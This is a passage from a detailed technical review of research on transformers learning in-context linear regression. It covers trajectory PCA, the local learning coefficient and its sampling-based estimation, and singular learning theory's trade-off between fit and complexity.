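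Carroll and colleagues conclude that the ridge solution in some sense influences the development of networks that end up elsewhere, and that this influence grows with M. The plot shows that networks pass near ridge on the way to dMMSE, but it gives less support to the claim that ridge influences their path, because they could pass near ridge without being affected by it.

The pattern does not depend much on the details of the network or the test set. Three smaller two-layer networks, with embedding sizes of 128 and 256, gave very similar component curves. The curves were also roughly the same with 16 sequences instead of 512.

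### Why predictions from a few examples matter most

Each component consists of 8,192 coefficients, called loadings, one for each prediction. To see which positions in a sequence matter, Carroll and colleagues averaged the absolute loadings over the sequences. For component i and position k, the average is

A(i, k) = (1/512) Σ_b |V(b, k; i)|

where b runs over the sequences. For the second component, this average is largest at the third, fourth and fifth predictions. The k-th prediction uses k − 1 examples, so these are the predictions from two, three and four examples.

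A rough calculation for M = 64 shows why ridge and dMMSE differ most there. With no examples, ridge predicts zero, and dMMSE predicts with the average of the training tasks. The squared length of that average is only about 8/64 = 0.125, compared with about 8 for a single task, so the two predictions nearly agree.

Each example then rules out most of the wrong tasks. The outputs of two independent tasks on the same input typically differ by about 4, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.35. About one wrong task in seven gives an output within two noise standard deviations of the observed one. Of the 63 wrong tasks, about nine remain plausible after one example, about one after two, and usually none after three. After one example, dMMSE still averages over enough tasks to give an estimate fairly close to ridge's. After two or three, it has usually identified the right task.

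Ridge gets information about only one direction from each example, so it still misses about three-quarters of the task's squared length after two examples and five-eighths after three. The gap between the predictors therefore opens at around the third prediction and shrinks with further examples. With more training tasks the gap opens a little later, since by the same estimate dMMSE needs about four examples to identify one task among 1,024.

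The first two predictions contribute strongly to the third component, and later predictions contribute most to the fourth. When Carroll and colleagues plotted the second component against the fourth, the path for 128 tasks turned away from ridge especially sharply.

### Random walks also turn

A turn in a PCA plot can appear without any change in what a network is learning. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, studied random walks, in which every step is random and independent of the steps before it. They proved that when the space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps, PCA turns the walk into a smooth curve. After s of n steps, the coordinate on the k-th component is proportional to

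cos(πks/n)

and that component explains a share 6/(π²k²) of the variance. This is 61% for the first component and 15% for the second.

The first coordinate thus moves steadily from one end of its range to the other, while the second turns around halfway and comes back. Because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, the plot of the second against the first is a parabola. This is one of the Lissajous figures, curves in which each coordinate oscillates at its own frequency. A random walk can therefore look like movement toward one place followed by a change of course. The blog post *the purposeful drunkard* shows that this effect depends on dimension. A walk in five dimensions still looks random, but one in 500 dimensions seems to follow a directed path across the plot.

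The steps don't have to be random. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) discusses the same problem in neuroscience, where signals can produce oscillating components just by varying smoothly over time. A network's outputs usually change gradually during training, so I would expect the effect here too. Carroll and colleagues describe the shapes in their plots as deformed Lissajous curves.

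They therefore treat the turns as meaningful only because the loss on new tasks supports them. That loss doesn't depend on PCA, and it reaches its minimum at the same step as the turn in the second component. They also computed distances to ridge and dMMSE from the full predictions instead of two components, and these distances confirm which networks are close to ridge at their critical times. Smoothness alone would not explain either result, or why the bend grows as M increases and is then replaced, at still larger M, by a path that ends at ridge.

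A commenter on *the purposeful drunkard* warns against the opposite mistake of dismissing every such turn. The commenter conjectures that when a process develops in stages, the first component tends to track its progress, and the second component turns near the midpoint of that progress, which can be far from the midpoint in training steps. The commenter had only a partial proof.

Comparing the components with those of simulated random walks would be better than the permutation test another reader suggests, which compares them with those of scrambled data. Scrambling that removes all correlations also removes the smoothness over time, so a random walk would pass the permutation test as easily as a real signal.

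### Checkpoint spacing and the missing variance

PCA weights every row equally, so the result depends on when the checkpoints were saved. Carroll and colleagues combined checkpoints saved every 100 steps with about 700 more spaced logarithmically, most of them early in training. About 30% of the combined set falls in the first 15,000 steps, compared with 10% under even spacing. This period contains the critical times of all the networks that later reached dMMSE.

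Using only the logarithmically spaced checkpoints gave plots similar to those from the combined set, but using only the evenly spaced ones gave noticeably different plots. Carroll and colleagues take this as a sign that other kinds of variation dominate on a linear time scale. The ranking of the components therefore depends partly on how heavily the checkpoints sample early training. A different choice of checkpoints could make the contrast between ridge and dMMSE less prominent for the same networks.

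The plot also leaves out 72.5% of the variance, so two points that coincide in it may be far apart in the full space, and a path that seems to run through ridge may only pass it at a distance. This is another reason to check the plot against distances in the full space.

Other studies report much higher percentages, but these are not always comparable. *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, 2023) analyzed about 150,000 checkpoints of image classifiers with a variant of PCA. Three dimensions accounted for 76% of the explained stress, a measure of how well a plot preserves the distances between all pairs of points. The formula uses the squares of the variances, so many small components hardly lower the result. For example, if two components held 20% and 7.5% of the variance and a thousand equal components shared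 the rest, the first two would explain 27.5% of the variance but 89% of the stress.

Some of the missing variance may be noise. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) reports a joint PCA of the training paths of Pythia language models of different sizes. The paths of all sizes overlap in the top components, while the lower components look more like noise. But in the regression networks, the fourth component still contains a clear trace of transient ridge, so the components beyond the first two are not all noise.

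### The detour on training tasks

Joint trajectory PCA shows that the detour also appears in a network's predictions on a task from its own training set, though it can be easy to miss in the loss on training tasks. Turnbull and Simon give an example with kernel regression, a simpler learning method that combines fixed features of the input. As they increased the number of training sequences for 16 tasks in five dimensions, the error on the training tasks fell steadily, while the error on new tasks fell and then rose.

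A simplified example with two axes shows how this can happen. The first coordinate is the fraction of the correct output that a network predicts from two examples, and the second is the fraction it predicts from fifteen. A network that always predicts zero is at (0, 0), and dMMSE is close to (1, 1). Ridge is at about (0.25, 1), because two examples cover a quarter of the eight directions and fifteen cover all of them.

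If the excess training loss is the squared distance to dMMSE, it is 2 at the start and about 0.56 at ridge. A network at (0.47, 0.47), on the straight line from the start to dMMSE, has the same loss as ridge, although ridge is nearly perfect with fifteen examples and this network is only about half right. The loss falls all the way along both the direct route and the route through ridge. In this picture, a network that takes the route through ridge first learns to use many examples well and only later learns to recognize a training task from a few.

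Joint trajectory PCA can also be useful where no formulas for ideal predictors exist because, unlike relative distance, it needs only the networks' outputs to compute its components. The components are harder to interpret without such formulas, though. Carroll and colleagues could identify the second component as the contrast between ridge and dMMSE because they could place both predictors in the plot.

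## Measuring the complexity of each solution with the local learning coefficient

Joint trajectory PCA and the distances to ridge and dMMSE describe a network's predictions, but not how precisely training had to set the weights to produce them. The dMMSE formula requires all M task vectors, or 8M numbers in eight dimensions, whereas the ridge formula requires none of them. A network that behaves like dMMSE might therefore need more precisely set weights as M grows, while one that behaves like ridge might not.

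To test this, Carroll and colleagues used the local learning coefficient (LLC), a measure of complexity that Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) introduced in *The Local Learning Coefficient*. The LLC comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions.

### Volume near a minimum

Suppose that training has reached weights w\* at a local minimum of the loss L, so that no nearby weights have a lower loss. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss exceeds L(w\*) by at most ε. In the simplest case, this volume shrinks as a power of ε:

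V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ for small ε

Here c is a constant and the exponent λ is the LLC. Each time the tolerated error ε halves, the volume shrinks by a factor of 2^λ, so it takes λ more bits to specify a region of weights that small.

Two losses with a single weight and a minimum at w = 0 show how the exponent arises:

- If L = w², the loss is at most ε when |w| ≤ ε^(1/2). This interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so the LLC is 1/2.
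- If L = w⁴, the loss is at most ε when |w| ≤ ε^(1/4). This interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so the LLC is 1/4.

For ε = 0.0001, the first interval is 0.02 long and the second is 0.2 long. The loss w⁴ stays close to its minimum over a wider interval, and its LLC is lower. Steepness alone does not change the LLC. With L = 100w², the interval is ten times shorter than with w², but it still shrinks as the square root of ε, so the LLC is still 1/2. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, therefore advise against picturing the LLC as the breadth of a valley.

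When each weight has its own term in the loss, the LLC is the sum of the weights' contributions. A quadratic term contributes 1/2, a quartic term 1/4, and a weight that doesn't affect the loss contributes nothing. If the loss is quadratic in all P weights, the LLC is P/2. Classical statistics measures complexity by the parameter count, which is the same at every minimum.

In neural networks, many changes to the weights have little or no effect on the loss. Minima with this property are called degenerate. Their LLC is below P/2 and can differ between solutions. Carroll and colleagues' main networks all have 2.65 million weights, so a parameter count cannot distinguish a memorizing network from one that behaves like ridge. The LLCs of these two networks can differ, up to a limit of about 1.3 million.

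Weights from successive layers multiply each other, which produces losses such as u²v². This loss is zero whenever either weight is zero. For this loss, the volume V(ε) shrinks like ε^(1/2)·log(1/ε), so the LLC is 1/2 even though the loss depends on two weights. The general formula for V(ε) includes a factor log(1/ε)^(m−1), where the whole number m, called the multiplicity, is 2 for u²v².

The LLC also depends on the architecture. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has one weight and mixes two functions:

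f(x, w) = w⁸ f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) f₂(x)

Let f₁ be the identity function and f₂ a random lookup table. The model computes f₂ at w = 0, and near that point the squared error grows like w¹⁶, which gives an LLC of 1/16. The model computes f₁ at w = 1, and near that point the squared error is quadratic, which gives an LLC of 1/2. The random table's lower LLC makes it simpler for this model, although its shortest description is much longer than the identity function's. The ridge and dMMSE formulas have no LLC of their own, so Carroll and colleagues could measure only the LLCs of networks that approximate them.

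### Estimating the LLC by sampling

Exact values are known for only a few kinds of model. For other networks, Lau and colleagues proposed an estimator that samples weights near w\* and records how much the loss rises on average. Each weight setting w has a probability proportional to

exp( −nβ·ℓ(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w\*‖² )

where ℓ is the loss on n sequences, β is called the inverse temperature and γ the localization strength. The first term favors weights with a low loss, and the second favors weights close to w\*. The estimate is

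λ̂ = nβ · ( average of ℓ(w) over the samples − ℓ(w\*) )

The factor nβ follows from the definition of the LLC. Let s be the rise in loss above the minimum. Because V(s) is proportional to s^λ, the volume of weights with a rise close to s is proportional to s^(λ−1). Sampling multiplies this by exp(−nβs). The sampled rises therefore follow a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ), so multiplying their average by nβ gives λ. With L = w², for example, the samples follow a Gaussian with variance 1/(2nβ), which is also their average loss, so the estimate is 1/2.

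This argument ignores the localization term and assumes a multiplicity of 1. For the loss u²v², with both weights between −1 and 1 and nβ = 30, the formula gives about 0.31 instead of 0.5. The estimate approaches 0.5 slowly as nβ grows.

Drawing the samples is the expensive part. Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training with added noise. A chain of samples starts at w\* and repeats the update

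w ← w − (η/2)·[ nβ·∇ℓ_m(w) + γ·(w − w\*) ] + Gaussian noise of variance η

Here η is the step size and ∇ℓ_m is the gradient of the loss on a batch of m sequences. The gradient term moves the weights toward lower loss, the localization term pulls them back toward w\*, and the noise moves them randomly through nearby values.

Carroll et al. and Hoogland et al. print this update without the minus sign and with γ/2 in place of γ. As printed, it would drive the weights toward higher loss and away from w\*. Both groups obtained mostly stable estimates, so this is probably a misprint and not a mistake in their code.

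### Carroll and colleagues' settings

For each set of weights, Carroll and colleagues ran eight chains of 4,000 steps. They discarded the first 2,500 steps of each chain as burn-in, the period in which a chain settles, and averaged the loss over the remaining 1,500. They used nβ = 30, a step size of 0.00005, a localization strength of 0.01 and batches of 1,024 sequences.

To choose the step size and nβ, they tried a grid of values on a few training runs and checkpoints and looked for a range in which the estimate did not depend on the step size. Within this range they chose the largest possible nβ, to get close to the theoretical recommendation, and then the largest possible step size, to keep the chains short. They used the same settings for all networks so that the estimates would be comparable.

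Theory recommends setting nβ to n/log n, which is about 148 for 1,024 sequences and about 72,000 for a million. Hoogland and colleagues explain that a large nβ forces the sampler to take smaller steps, until the gradient overwhelms the noise and the chain explores too slowly. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) also reports that researchers depart from the theoretical temperature to make the sampler behave better.

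The LLC is defined in terms of vanishingly small rises in loss, but at nβ = 30, an estimate of 30 means that the sampled weights have a loss 1.0 higher than the trained network's. This increase is eight times the noise variance. The estimates therefore describe a much wider region than the definition does, and comparisons between networks are safer to rely on than the absolute values.

The localization strength is also unusually low. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) recommends a value that lets the samples cover the volume around the minimum without reaching neighboring minima. Lau and colleagues suggest values from 1 to 10. With Carroll and colleagues' settings, the localization term pulls a weight back toward w\* by only 0.000025% of its distance per step, or about 0.1% over a whole chain, compared with 1% per step in Hoogland and colleagues' regression experiments.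 So mostly the loss and the limited number of steps kept Carroll and colleagues' samples near w\*, and much longer chains might have given different estimates.

### Did the chains settle?

Carroll and colleagues checked the chains by inspecting plots of the loss along each one and using the Gelman–Rubin statistic, which compares different chains. They also used the Geweke diagnostic, which compares the mean of the first 10% of a chain after burn-in with the mean of the last 50%. Geweke values between −2 and 2 usually indicate that a chain has settled, but most of their chains were far outside this range. They attributed this to the diagnostic's sensitivity to tiny trends and instead expressed the difference between the two means as a percentage of the overall mean. This difference was below 1% for 16 of 25 checkpoints and below 2% for 22.

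This percentage is a lenient test if it refers to the loss itself, as the description suggests, because the LLC depends only on how far the loss rises above its starting value. If the loss starts at 1.0 and the samples average 1.1, a 1% drift in the loss amounts to about a tenth of the estimate.

The chains that had clearly not settled came from the final checkpoints of networks trained on few tasks, which are memorizing networks. Lau and colleagues warn that overly short chains tend to underestimate the LLC. Part of any measured increase in the LLC of memorizing networks as M grows could therefore come from underestimates at the smallest M.

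### Tests against exact values

Deep linear networks allow a direct check of the estimator because mathematicians have derived exact formulas for their learning coefficients. These networks multiply the input by several weight matrices in a row, without the nonlinear steps of an ordinary network. Lau and colleagues randomly generated several hundred of them, with up to 100 million weights, and found that the estimates closely followed the theoretical values. However, they compared each estimate with the lowest LLC among all the best solutions rather than the exact LLC at the point they had sampled.

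Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) closed this gap in *From Global to Local* by constructing weights whose own LLC they could calculate. They tested five samplers and found that plain SGLD, the kind Carroll and colleagues used, was quite sensitive to the step size. At step sizes where its average error was near zero, many chains diverged. It was accurate at typical solutions but consistently underestimated the LLC at the most degenerate ones. Versions that adapt the step size to each weight worked over a wider range of step sizes and more often ranked solutions in the correct order.

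They also compared samplers on a small language model, for which no exact values exist. When the step size was too large, a sampler using the adaptive method RMSProp failed visibly, while plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong numbers. Carroll and colleagues searched for a range of stable step sizes, which offers some protection against this. But if the ridge solution is more degenerate than the memorizing ones, plain SGLD could still underestimate its LLC more than theirs and exaggerate the difference between them.

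No theorem guarantees that SGLD samples these regions correctly. The usual proofs assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows with distance, and Hitchcock and Hoogland show that deep linear networks with more than one layer violate this condition. They regard the sampler's success in practice as unexplained.

The estimator subtracts the loss at w\*, and any error in this baseline can also distort the estimate, because it is multiplied by nβ. An error of 0.01 shifts the estimate by only 0.3 at nβ = 30, but by about 720 at the theoretically recommended value for a million sequences. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) tests this problem on the losses u² and u²v² by adding a hidden constant to the loss and random noise to every evaluation. Adding a constant doesn't change the variance of the loss, which is λ/(nβ)² in the gamma distribution above,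 so the LLC can be calculated from the variance without knowing the constant. Evaluation noise does increase the variance, however, and needs its own correction.

LLC estimates can also detect differences that the training loss does not show. Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier with different learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of momentum, which carries part of each training step over into the next. Most of the networks reached a training loss near zero, but those with higher learning rates, smaller batches or more momentum had lower LLCs and classified new images better. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also notes that LLC estimates can separate networks with similar losses. Because training settings can affect the LLC, comparisons are informative only if those settings are the same, as they were across Carroll and colleagues' values of M.

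### LLCs of the finished networks

Carroll and colleagues found that the LLC rises with M among the networks that ended up near dMMSE. At small M, their LLCs are below that of the network trained on unlimited tasks, which represents the ridge solution. They rise above it in the range of M where transient ridge begins. Networks trained on many tasks stay near ridge and have LLCs close to the unlimited network's.

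This order fits the explanation Carroll and colleagues propose, that training first favors a simple solution and later a more accurate one. With very few tasks, the memorizing solution is both simpler and more accurate than ridge, so learning ridge first would bring no advantage. With more tasks, the memorizing solution is still more accurate but no longer simpler.

The LLC of the memorizing networks levels off above M = 32, which Carroll and colleagues did not expect. Each additional task adds eight numbers to dMMSE, so the LLC could keep growing by up to 4 per task if a network stored them all precisely. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the networks may approximate dMMSE only incompletely by the end of training.

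The low value of nβ may also contribute to this plateau. If the sampled weights lost all information about the individual tasks but still produced predictions like ridge's, their loss would rise by the gap between ridge and dMMSE, which is roughly 1 when M is 64. Forgetting the tasks could therefore add only about 30 to the estimate at nβ = 30, whereas precisely storing 64 tasks in eight dimensions could contribute up to 256 to the true LLC. The gap between ridge and dMMSE also narrows as M grows, which would limit the estimate further. Repeating the measurement with a larger nβ would show whether the plateau comes from the networks or from the estimation settings.

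The comparison with ridge is also inexact. V(ε) depends on the loss, which depends on the training tasks, so the same weights can have different LLCs for different task sets. A strict comparison at M = 64 would need the LLC of a ridge-like network under the loss for those 64 tasks. No fully trained network provides this, because the network trained on 64 tasks ends up near dMMSE. The value for unlimited tasks serves as a substitute. At large M, no network reaches dMMSE, so the LLC of the memorizing solution is unknown.

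Carroll and colleagues repeated the measurements with three smaller two-layer networks and found similar patterns. They compared each network with one of the same architecture trained on unlimited tasks, because LLCs from different architectures are not on the same scale.

### A spike at some critical times

Carroll and colleagues estimated the LLC at checkpoints throughout each run, as well as in the finished networks, to see how it changed during training. Except at very small M, the LLC curves broadly follow the curve for unlimited tasks, with a brief early plateau, then a rise, and a decline late in training.

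For some of the smaller intermediate values of M, the LLC also spikes around the critical time, when the loss on new tasks is lowest, as expected if the network moves from a simpler solution near ridge to a more complex one near dMMSE. For larger intermediate M, the spike is weaker or absent. These networks still have a higher LLC than the unlimited network, both during the shift and at the end of training, but their LLC curves don't show a distinct transition.

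Carroll and colleagues point out that at these larger values of M, the critical time comes near or during the general decline. That decline, which is unrelated to the number of tasks, could therefore hide a smaller rise due to memorization.

### Developmental stages with unlimited tasks

Hoogland and colleagues had already studied such a decline in a smaller regression transformer with about 50,000 weights. They trained it on unlimited tasks in four dimensions, so it had no fixed set of tasks to memorize. They divided training into stages at the points where the LLC curve briefly flattened, and then looked for changes in the network's behavior and weights:

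- Up to step 1,000, the network learned to predict approximately zero for every input, which is the best prediction that ignores the examples.
- From step 1,000 to 40,000, it learned to use the examples, and the LLC rose. From about step 23,000, predictions late in the sequence stopped improving, while those from only a few examples kept getting better.
- From step 40,000 to 320,000, the LLC fell in two stages. Performance on typical sequences continued to improve, but the network became worse at handling unusually large inputs.
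- After step 320,000, Hoogland and colleagues found no further significant changes.

During the two stages of decline, many weights in the network's layer normalization modules fell to nearly zero, which Hoogland and colleagues call a collapse. Such a module rescales a vector, multiplies each entry by a learned weight, and adds a constant. If the weight and constant for an entry are both zero, the next layer receives nothing from that entry. The next layer's weights for that entry can take any value without affecting the output, so they no longer contribute to the LLC. The collapse occurred even though Hoogland and colleagues did not use weight decay or dropout, two common methods that discourage complex solutions.

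Other parts of the network also became simpler. Late in the second stage, the network began to encode the inputs x and outputs y in the same few dimensions instead of separate ones. Several attention heads, the units that carry information between positions, came to attend to fixed positions regardless of the sequence's contents.

Hoogland and colleagues do not claim that the collapse fully explains the falling LLC. In theory, a weight must be exactly zero to leave other weights free to vary, and many of the collapsed weights are merely small. Other changes may also contribute, and the experiments show only that the collapse and the drop in the LLC happen at the same time.

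Carroll and colleagues suggest that a similar collapse may cause the late decline in their own networks. Their evidence is the similar shape of the curves. Their main network has about 50 times as many weights and a different training schedule, so the timing of the stages in the smaller network does not apply to it. But the decline in the network trained on unlimited tasks shows that the LLC can fall without a network moving from one ideal predictor to the other. The network can keep making nearly the same predictions while its weights change to a simpler way of producing them.

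### Checkpoints that are not minima

The definition of the LLC requires a local minimum, but most checkpoints are not minima, because training is still reducing the loss. The estimator still returns a number for these checkpoints, but its meaning is less certain. If the loss slopes downward near the checkpoint, the samples can have a lower average loss than the starting point, which makes the estimate negative. Lau and colleagues recommend smaller steps, shorter chains or stronger localization in such cases. But localization that is too strong makes the samples insensitive to the shape of the loss.

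Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable estimates throughout training when localization was strong enough. Carroll and colleagues also report stable estimates and stress the localization strength, but their printed value of 0.01 would have had almost no effect over 4,000 steps. The spike near the critical time is therefore weaker evidence than the LLCs of the finished networks, since it occurs while the network is moving from one solution to another, when its weights are least likely to be at a minimum.

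A smaller mismatch with the theory is that the LLC assumes a loss that comes from independent observations, while the regression loss averages over predictions within the same sequence, which share examples. Hoogland and colleagues compared this loss with a version that satisfies the assumption. The ranking of the checkpoints by LLC was the same, and the values hardly changed except at the final checkpoint.

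*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes a related measure that doesn't require the network to be at a minimum of the loss. It uses the volume of nearby weights that produce outputs close to the network's, rather than the volume with low loss. Every checkpoint minimizes the difference from its own outputs, so the method needs no localization term. It also needs far fewer samples than SGLD. It could provide an independent check on whether the regression networks' complexity really spikes as they leave the ridge solution.

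## Explanation by a trade-off between fit and complexity

Carroll and colleagues propose that training trades accuracy against simplicity, and that accuracy counts for more as training continues. This would explain why a network first approaches ridge, the simpler solution, and later leaves it for dMMSE, the more accurate one. Panwar and colleagues had suggested that training favors simple solutions, which accounts for the approach to ridge but not the later departure. A preference for accuracy alone would lead the network to dMMSE without explaining why it approaches ridge first. Wurgaft and colleagues reach a similar conclusion to Carroll and colleagues, using a formula that they fit to networks' predictions.

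### The free energy of a solution

Carroll and colleagues take the trade-off from singular learning theory, where it is a theorem about Bayesian inference. This inference is separate from the one that produces ridge and dMMSE. Those predictors use Bayes' rule to infer a task from the examples in one context. The theorem concerns a learner that uses Bayes' rule to infer the weights of a network from all its training data. Such a learner never settles on one set of weights w. It gives each one a probability proportional to

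φ(w)·exp(−n·ℓ(w))

where φ is a prior over weights, n is the number of training samples and ℓ is the average negative log likelihood, a loss that is low when the network makes the data probable.

With more data, the probability concentrates in a few separate regions of weight space. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) calls these regions internal models and describes Bayesian learning as selection between them as the dataset grows. The total probability of a region is proportional to Z, the integral of the expression above over that region, and −log Z is the region's free energy. According to *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025), the region with the lowest free energy dominates, and the probability of every other region is exponentially smaller.

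The free energy follows from the volume law that defines the LLC. Let u be the best set of weights in the region, and suppose that the volume of weights with a loss within ε of ℓ(u) is c·ε^λ. If the prior is roughly constant there, its value can go into c, and the integral becomes

Z ≈ exp(−n·ℓ(u)) · ∫ exp(−nε)·cλε^(λ−1) dε = exp(−n·ℓ(u)) · c·Γ(λ+1)·n^(−λ)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial. Taking the negative logarithm gives Watanabe's free energy formula, named after the statistician Sumio Watanabe:

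free energy = n·ℓ(u) + λ·log n + smaller terms

The full theorem, which *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents, also involves the multiplicity m, which contributes −(m−1)·log log n.

The first term penalizes inaccuracy and the second penalizes complexity. Doubling the data doubles the first term but adds only 0.69λ to the second, so with enough data, a difference in accuracy outweighs any fixed difference in complexity.

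### When the preference switches

Let u now be a simple, less accurate solution and v a complex, more accurate one. If the smaller terms cancel, the log-odds of the region around u against the region around v are

(λ_v − λ_u)·log n − (ℓ_u − ℓ_v)·n

The learner uses the simple solution while log(n)/n is greater than the ratio of the loss gap to the gap in local learning coefficient (LLC). It switches to the more complex solution when log(n)/n falls to that ratio.

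With a loss gap of 0.01 and an LLC gap of 20, after 1,000 samples the simple solution has an advantage of 138 from its lower complexity and a disadvantage of 10 from its higher loss. After 100,000 samples, the advantage is 230 and the disadvantage is 1,000. The preferred solution switches near n = 19,800, where the advantage and disadvantage are equal. Halving the loss gap or doubling the LLC gap moves the switch to about 42,600.

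The switch is abrupt, with the probability of the complex solution in the first case rising from 1% to 99% between about 19,300 and 20,300 samples. A simple phase need not occur. The ratio log(n)/n never exceeds 1/e, or about 0.37, so if the loss gap is more than 0.37 times the LLC gap, the formula gives the accurate solution the higher probability at every n.

Applying the formula to regression requires converting squared error to negative log likelihood, which for Gaussian noise is the squared error divided by 2σ², plus a constant. With Carroll and colleagues' noise variance of 0.125, a gap of 0.01 in squared error becomes 0.04 per prediction. Each training sequence contains 16 predictions, so if n counts sequences, the gap is 0.64. Rescaling the loss does not change the LLC, so the switch comes after about 160 sequences instead of 19,800.

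### Predictions for few, intermediate and many tasks

Carroll and colleagues apply the formula to two sets of weights, one that behaves like ridge and one that behaves like dMMSE. They expect the loss gap between the two to shrink as M grows, since dMMSE itself becomes more like ridge. They also expect the LLC of the dMMSE-like weights to rise, since the network has more tasks to memorize. This leads to three predictions:

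- With few tasks, the dMMSE-like weights are both more accurate and simpler. The formula never favors ridge, so training should lead directly to dMMSE.
- With an intermediate number, they are more accurate but more complex. Training should lead toward ridge and then turn to dMMSE, and the turn should come later as M grows.
- With many tasks, they are only slightly more accurate and much more complex. Training should lead to ridge and stay there for the whole run.

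They expect gradual changes between these cases, because the preference is weaker there.

The first two predictions agree well with the measurements. Carroll and colleagues computed the losses of the ridge and dMMSE formulas on the training tasks for each M, and the gap between them narrowed as M grew. Each finished network had a loss close to that of the predictor it resembled. The LLC of the memorizing networks starts below that of the unlimited network and rises above it roughly where transient ridge begins. The critical time also increases with M.

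The prediction for many tasks has much less support. No network trained on many tasks reaches dMMSE, so nobody has measured how complex that solution would be. The loss gap between ridge and dMMSE is also still sizable at the boundary, because it shrinks slowly as the number of tasks M grows. Each additional example rules out about six in seven of the wrong tasks, so dMMSE needs only one more example to identify a task when M is seven times as large. By a rough estimate, the gap with 362 tasks, where networks begin to stay near ridge, is still about three-quarters of the gap with 64 tasks, where they leave it. The shrinking gap alone can hardly explain why the behavior changes so much over this range.

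### Training is not Bayesian inference

The theorem describes a probability distribution over all weights, but a network in training follows a single path through them. *Math for AI safety* calls it a central open question whether the geometry of singular learning theory also predicts which solutions gradient descent selects. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) says experiments have verified the theory for Bayesian learning in small models, but calls the theory's connection to ordinary training a conjecture.

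Carroll and colleagues propose that training follows an unknown principle of "dynamic internal model selection", in which the loss and the LLC are the main factors. They draw on nonlinear dynamics, where the degeneracy of a potential's critical points influences how a system moves downhill in that potential. A network moves downhill in its loss in much the same way.

With 64 tasks, the formula predicts the switch from ridge to dMMSE much earlier than it happens in training. Ridge's squared error is higher than dMMSE's by roughly 1, which is 64 in log likelihood per sequence. Even if the LLC gap were 1.3 million, the upper limit for this network, the formula would put the switch at about 260,000 sequences, or 250 training steps. The real network reached its lowest loss on new tasks at step 9,200, after 9.4 million sequences, and only then began to move away from ridge. The formula is not reliable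 when n is smaller than the number of weights, but the comparison still rules out reading n as the number of training sequences. Carroll and colleagues use the formula only to predict the order of events, and their evidence supports only that use.

Real networks also move away from ridge gradually, whereas a Bayesian learner would shift nearly all its probability away from it in a small fraction of the time it had spent near it.

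### The terms the formula leaves out

Carroll and colleagues assume that the smaller terms of the two free energies cancel, and they acknowledge that a difference between them could matter, especially at low n. The derivation above shows that this difference can be large, because the factor Γ(λ+1) in Z reduces the penalty on complex solutions. Suppose that the two solutions have LLCs of 100 and 120 and the same constant c. The factor then lowers the complex solution's free energy by 94 relative to the simpler one's, and the switch comes near 8,700 samples instead of 19,800. The constants can also differ, because they depend on the steepness of the loss and on the prior, so the switch can come earlier or later than it would if the smaller terms canceled.

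The smaller terms also matter for grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training data and much later learns a rule that works on new data. Carroll and colleagues describe this as a move to a simpler solution with equal loss. The two leading terms would favor the simpler solution from the start, so only the smaller terms could account for the initial memorization.

The plateau in the measured LLC above 32 tasks is a more direct problem for the regression case. If the LLC of the memorizing solution really stops rising, only the shrinking loss gap can delay the switch as M grows further. By the same rough estimate as before, this gap shrinks by about a fifth between 32 and 128 tasks, which would delay the formula's switch by about a quarter, but the critical time increases 4.6-fold. The true LLC may keep rising, but the measured LLCs support only the claim that the memorizing solution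 becomes more complex than ridge, not that growing complexity sets the timing.

Another assumption is that a network's final weights are the ones that influence the path of training earlier on. Carroll and colleagues consider an alternative in which an intermediate solution governs the approach to ridge, and other weights govern what follows. They cannot directly find such a solution and measure its LLC, so they tracked the LLC throughout training. The spike near some critical times is consistent with this alternative, but it appears for only some values of M.

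### A weighted mixture of the two predictors

Wurgaft and colleagues describe a network by its predictions alone. They model these predictions at each point in training as a mixture:

prediction = p·(dMMSE prediction) + (1 − p)·(ridge prediction)

The weight p is the probability that a Bayesian learner choosing between the two predictors would assign to dMMSE. In terms of the log-odds η, p = 1/(1 + exp(−η)). In the earlier one-dimensional example with a single observation of 0.6, dMMSE estimated the task as 0.98 and ridge as 0.48. The mixture gives 0.54 for η = −2, 0.73 for η = 0 and 0.92 for η = 2.

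The log-odds depend on the number of training steps N and the number of tasks M:

η = γ·N^(1−α)·ΔL − ΔC

Here ΔL is the amount by which ridge's average loss on the training tasks exceeds dMMSE's, and ΔC is the penalty for dMMSE's greater complexity. Early in training the penalty dominates, so the mixture is close to ridge. The term containing ΔL grows with N and eventually outweighs the penalty.

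For an ideal Bayesian learner, the evidence for dMMSE would grow in proportion to N. Wurgaft and colleagues assume that networks learn less efficiently, with their loss approaching its final value as A/N^α, a power law observed in many networks. The reduction in loss, summed over N steps, is proportional to N^(1−α), and they use this sum to define an effective number of samples. If α = 0.5, for example, 100 times as much training gives only 10 times as much evidence.

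Wurgaft and colleagues calculate the effective number of samples by dividing by the predictor's loss. That loss differs between ridge and dMMSE and changes with M, but the formula simplifies by treating the result as a single constant, γ. The N^(1−α) term is therefore more a reasonable modeling choice than a derived law.

### Measuring complexity by file compression

The complexity penalty comes from algorithmic information theory. The Kolmogorov complexity C of a predictor is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it, and the theory gives each predictor a prior probability proportional to 2^(−C). Wurgaft and colleagues replace C with C^β, to allow for the difference between a short program and a solution that is easy for a transformer to learn. The penalty is then

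ΔC = log 2 · (C_dMMSE^β − C_ridge^β)

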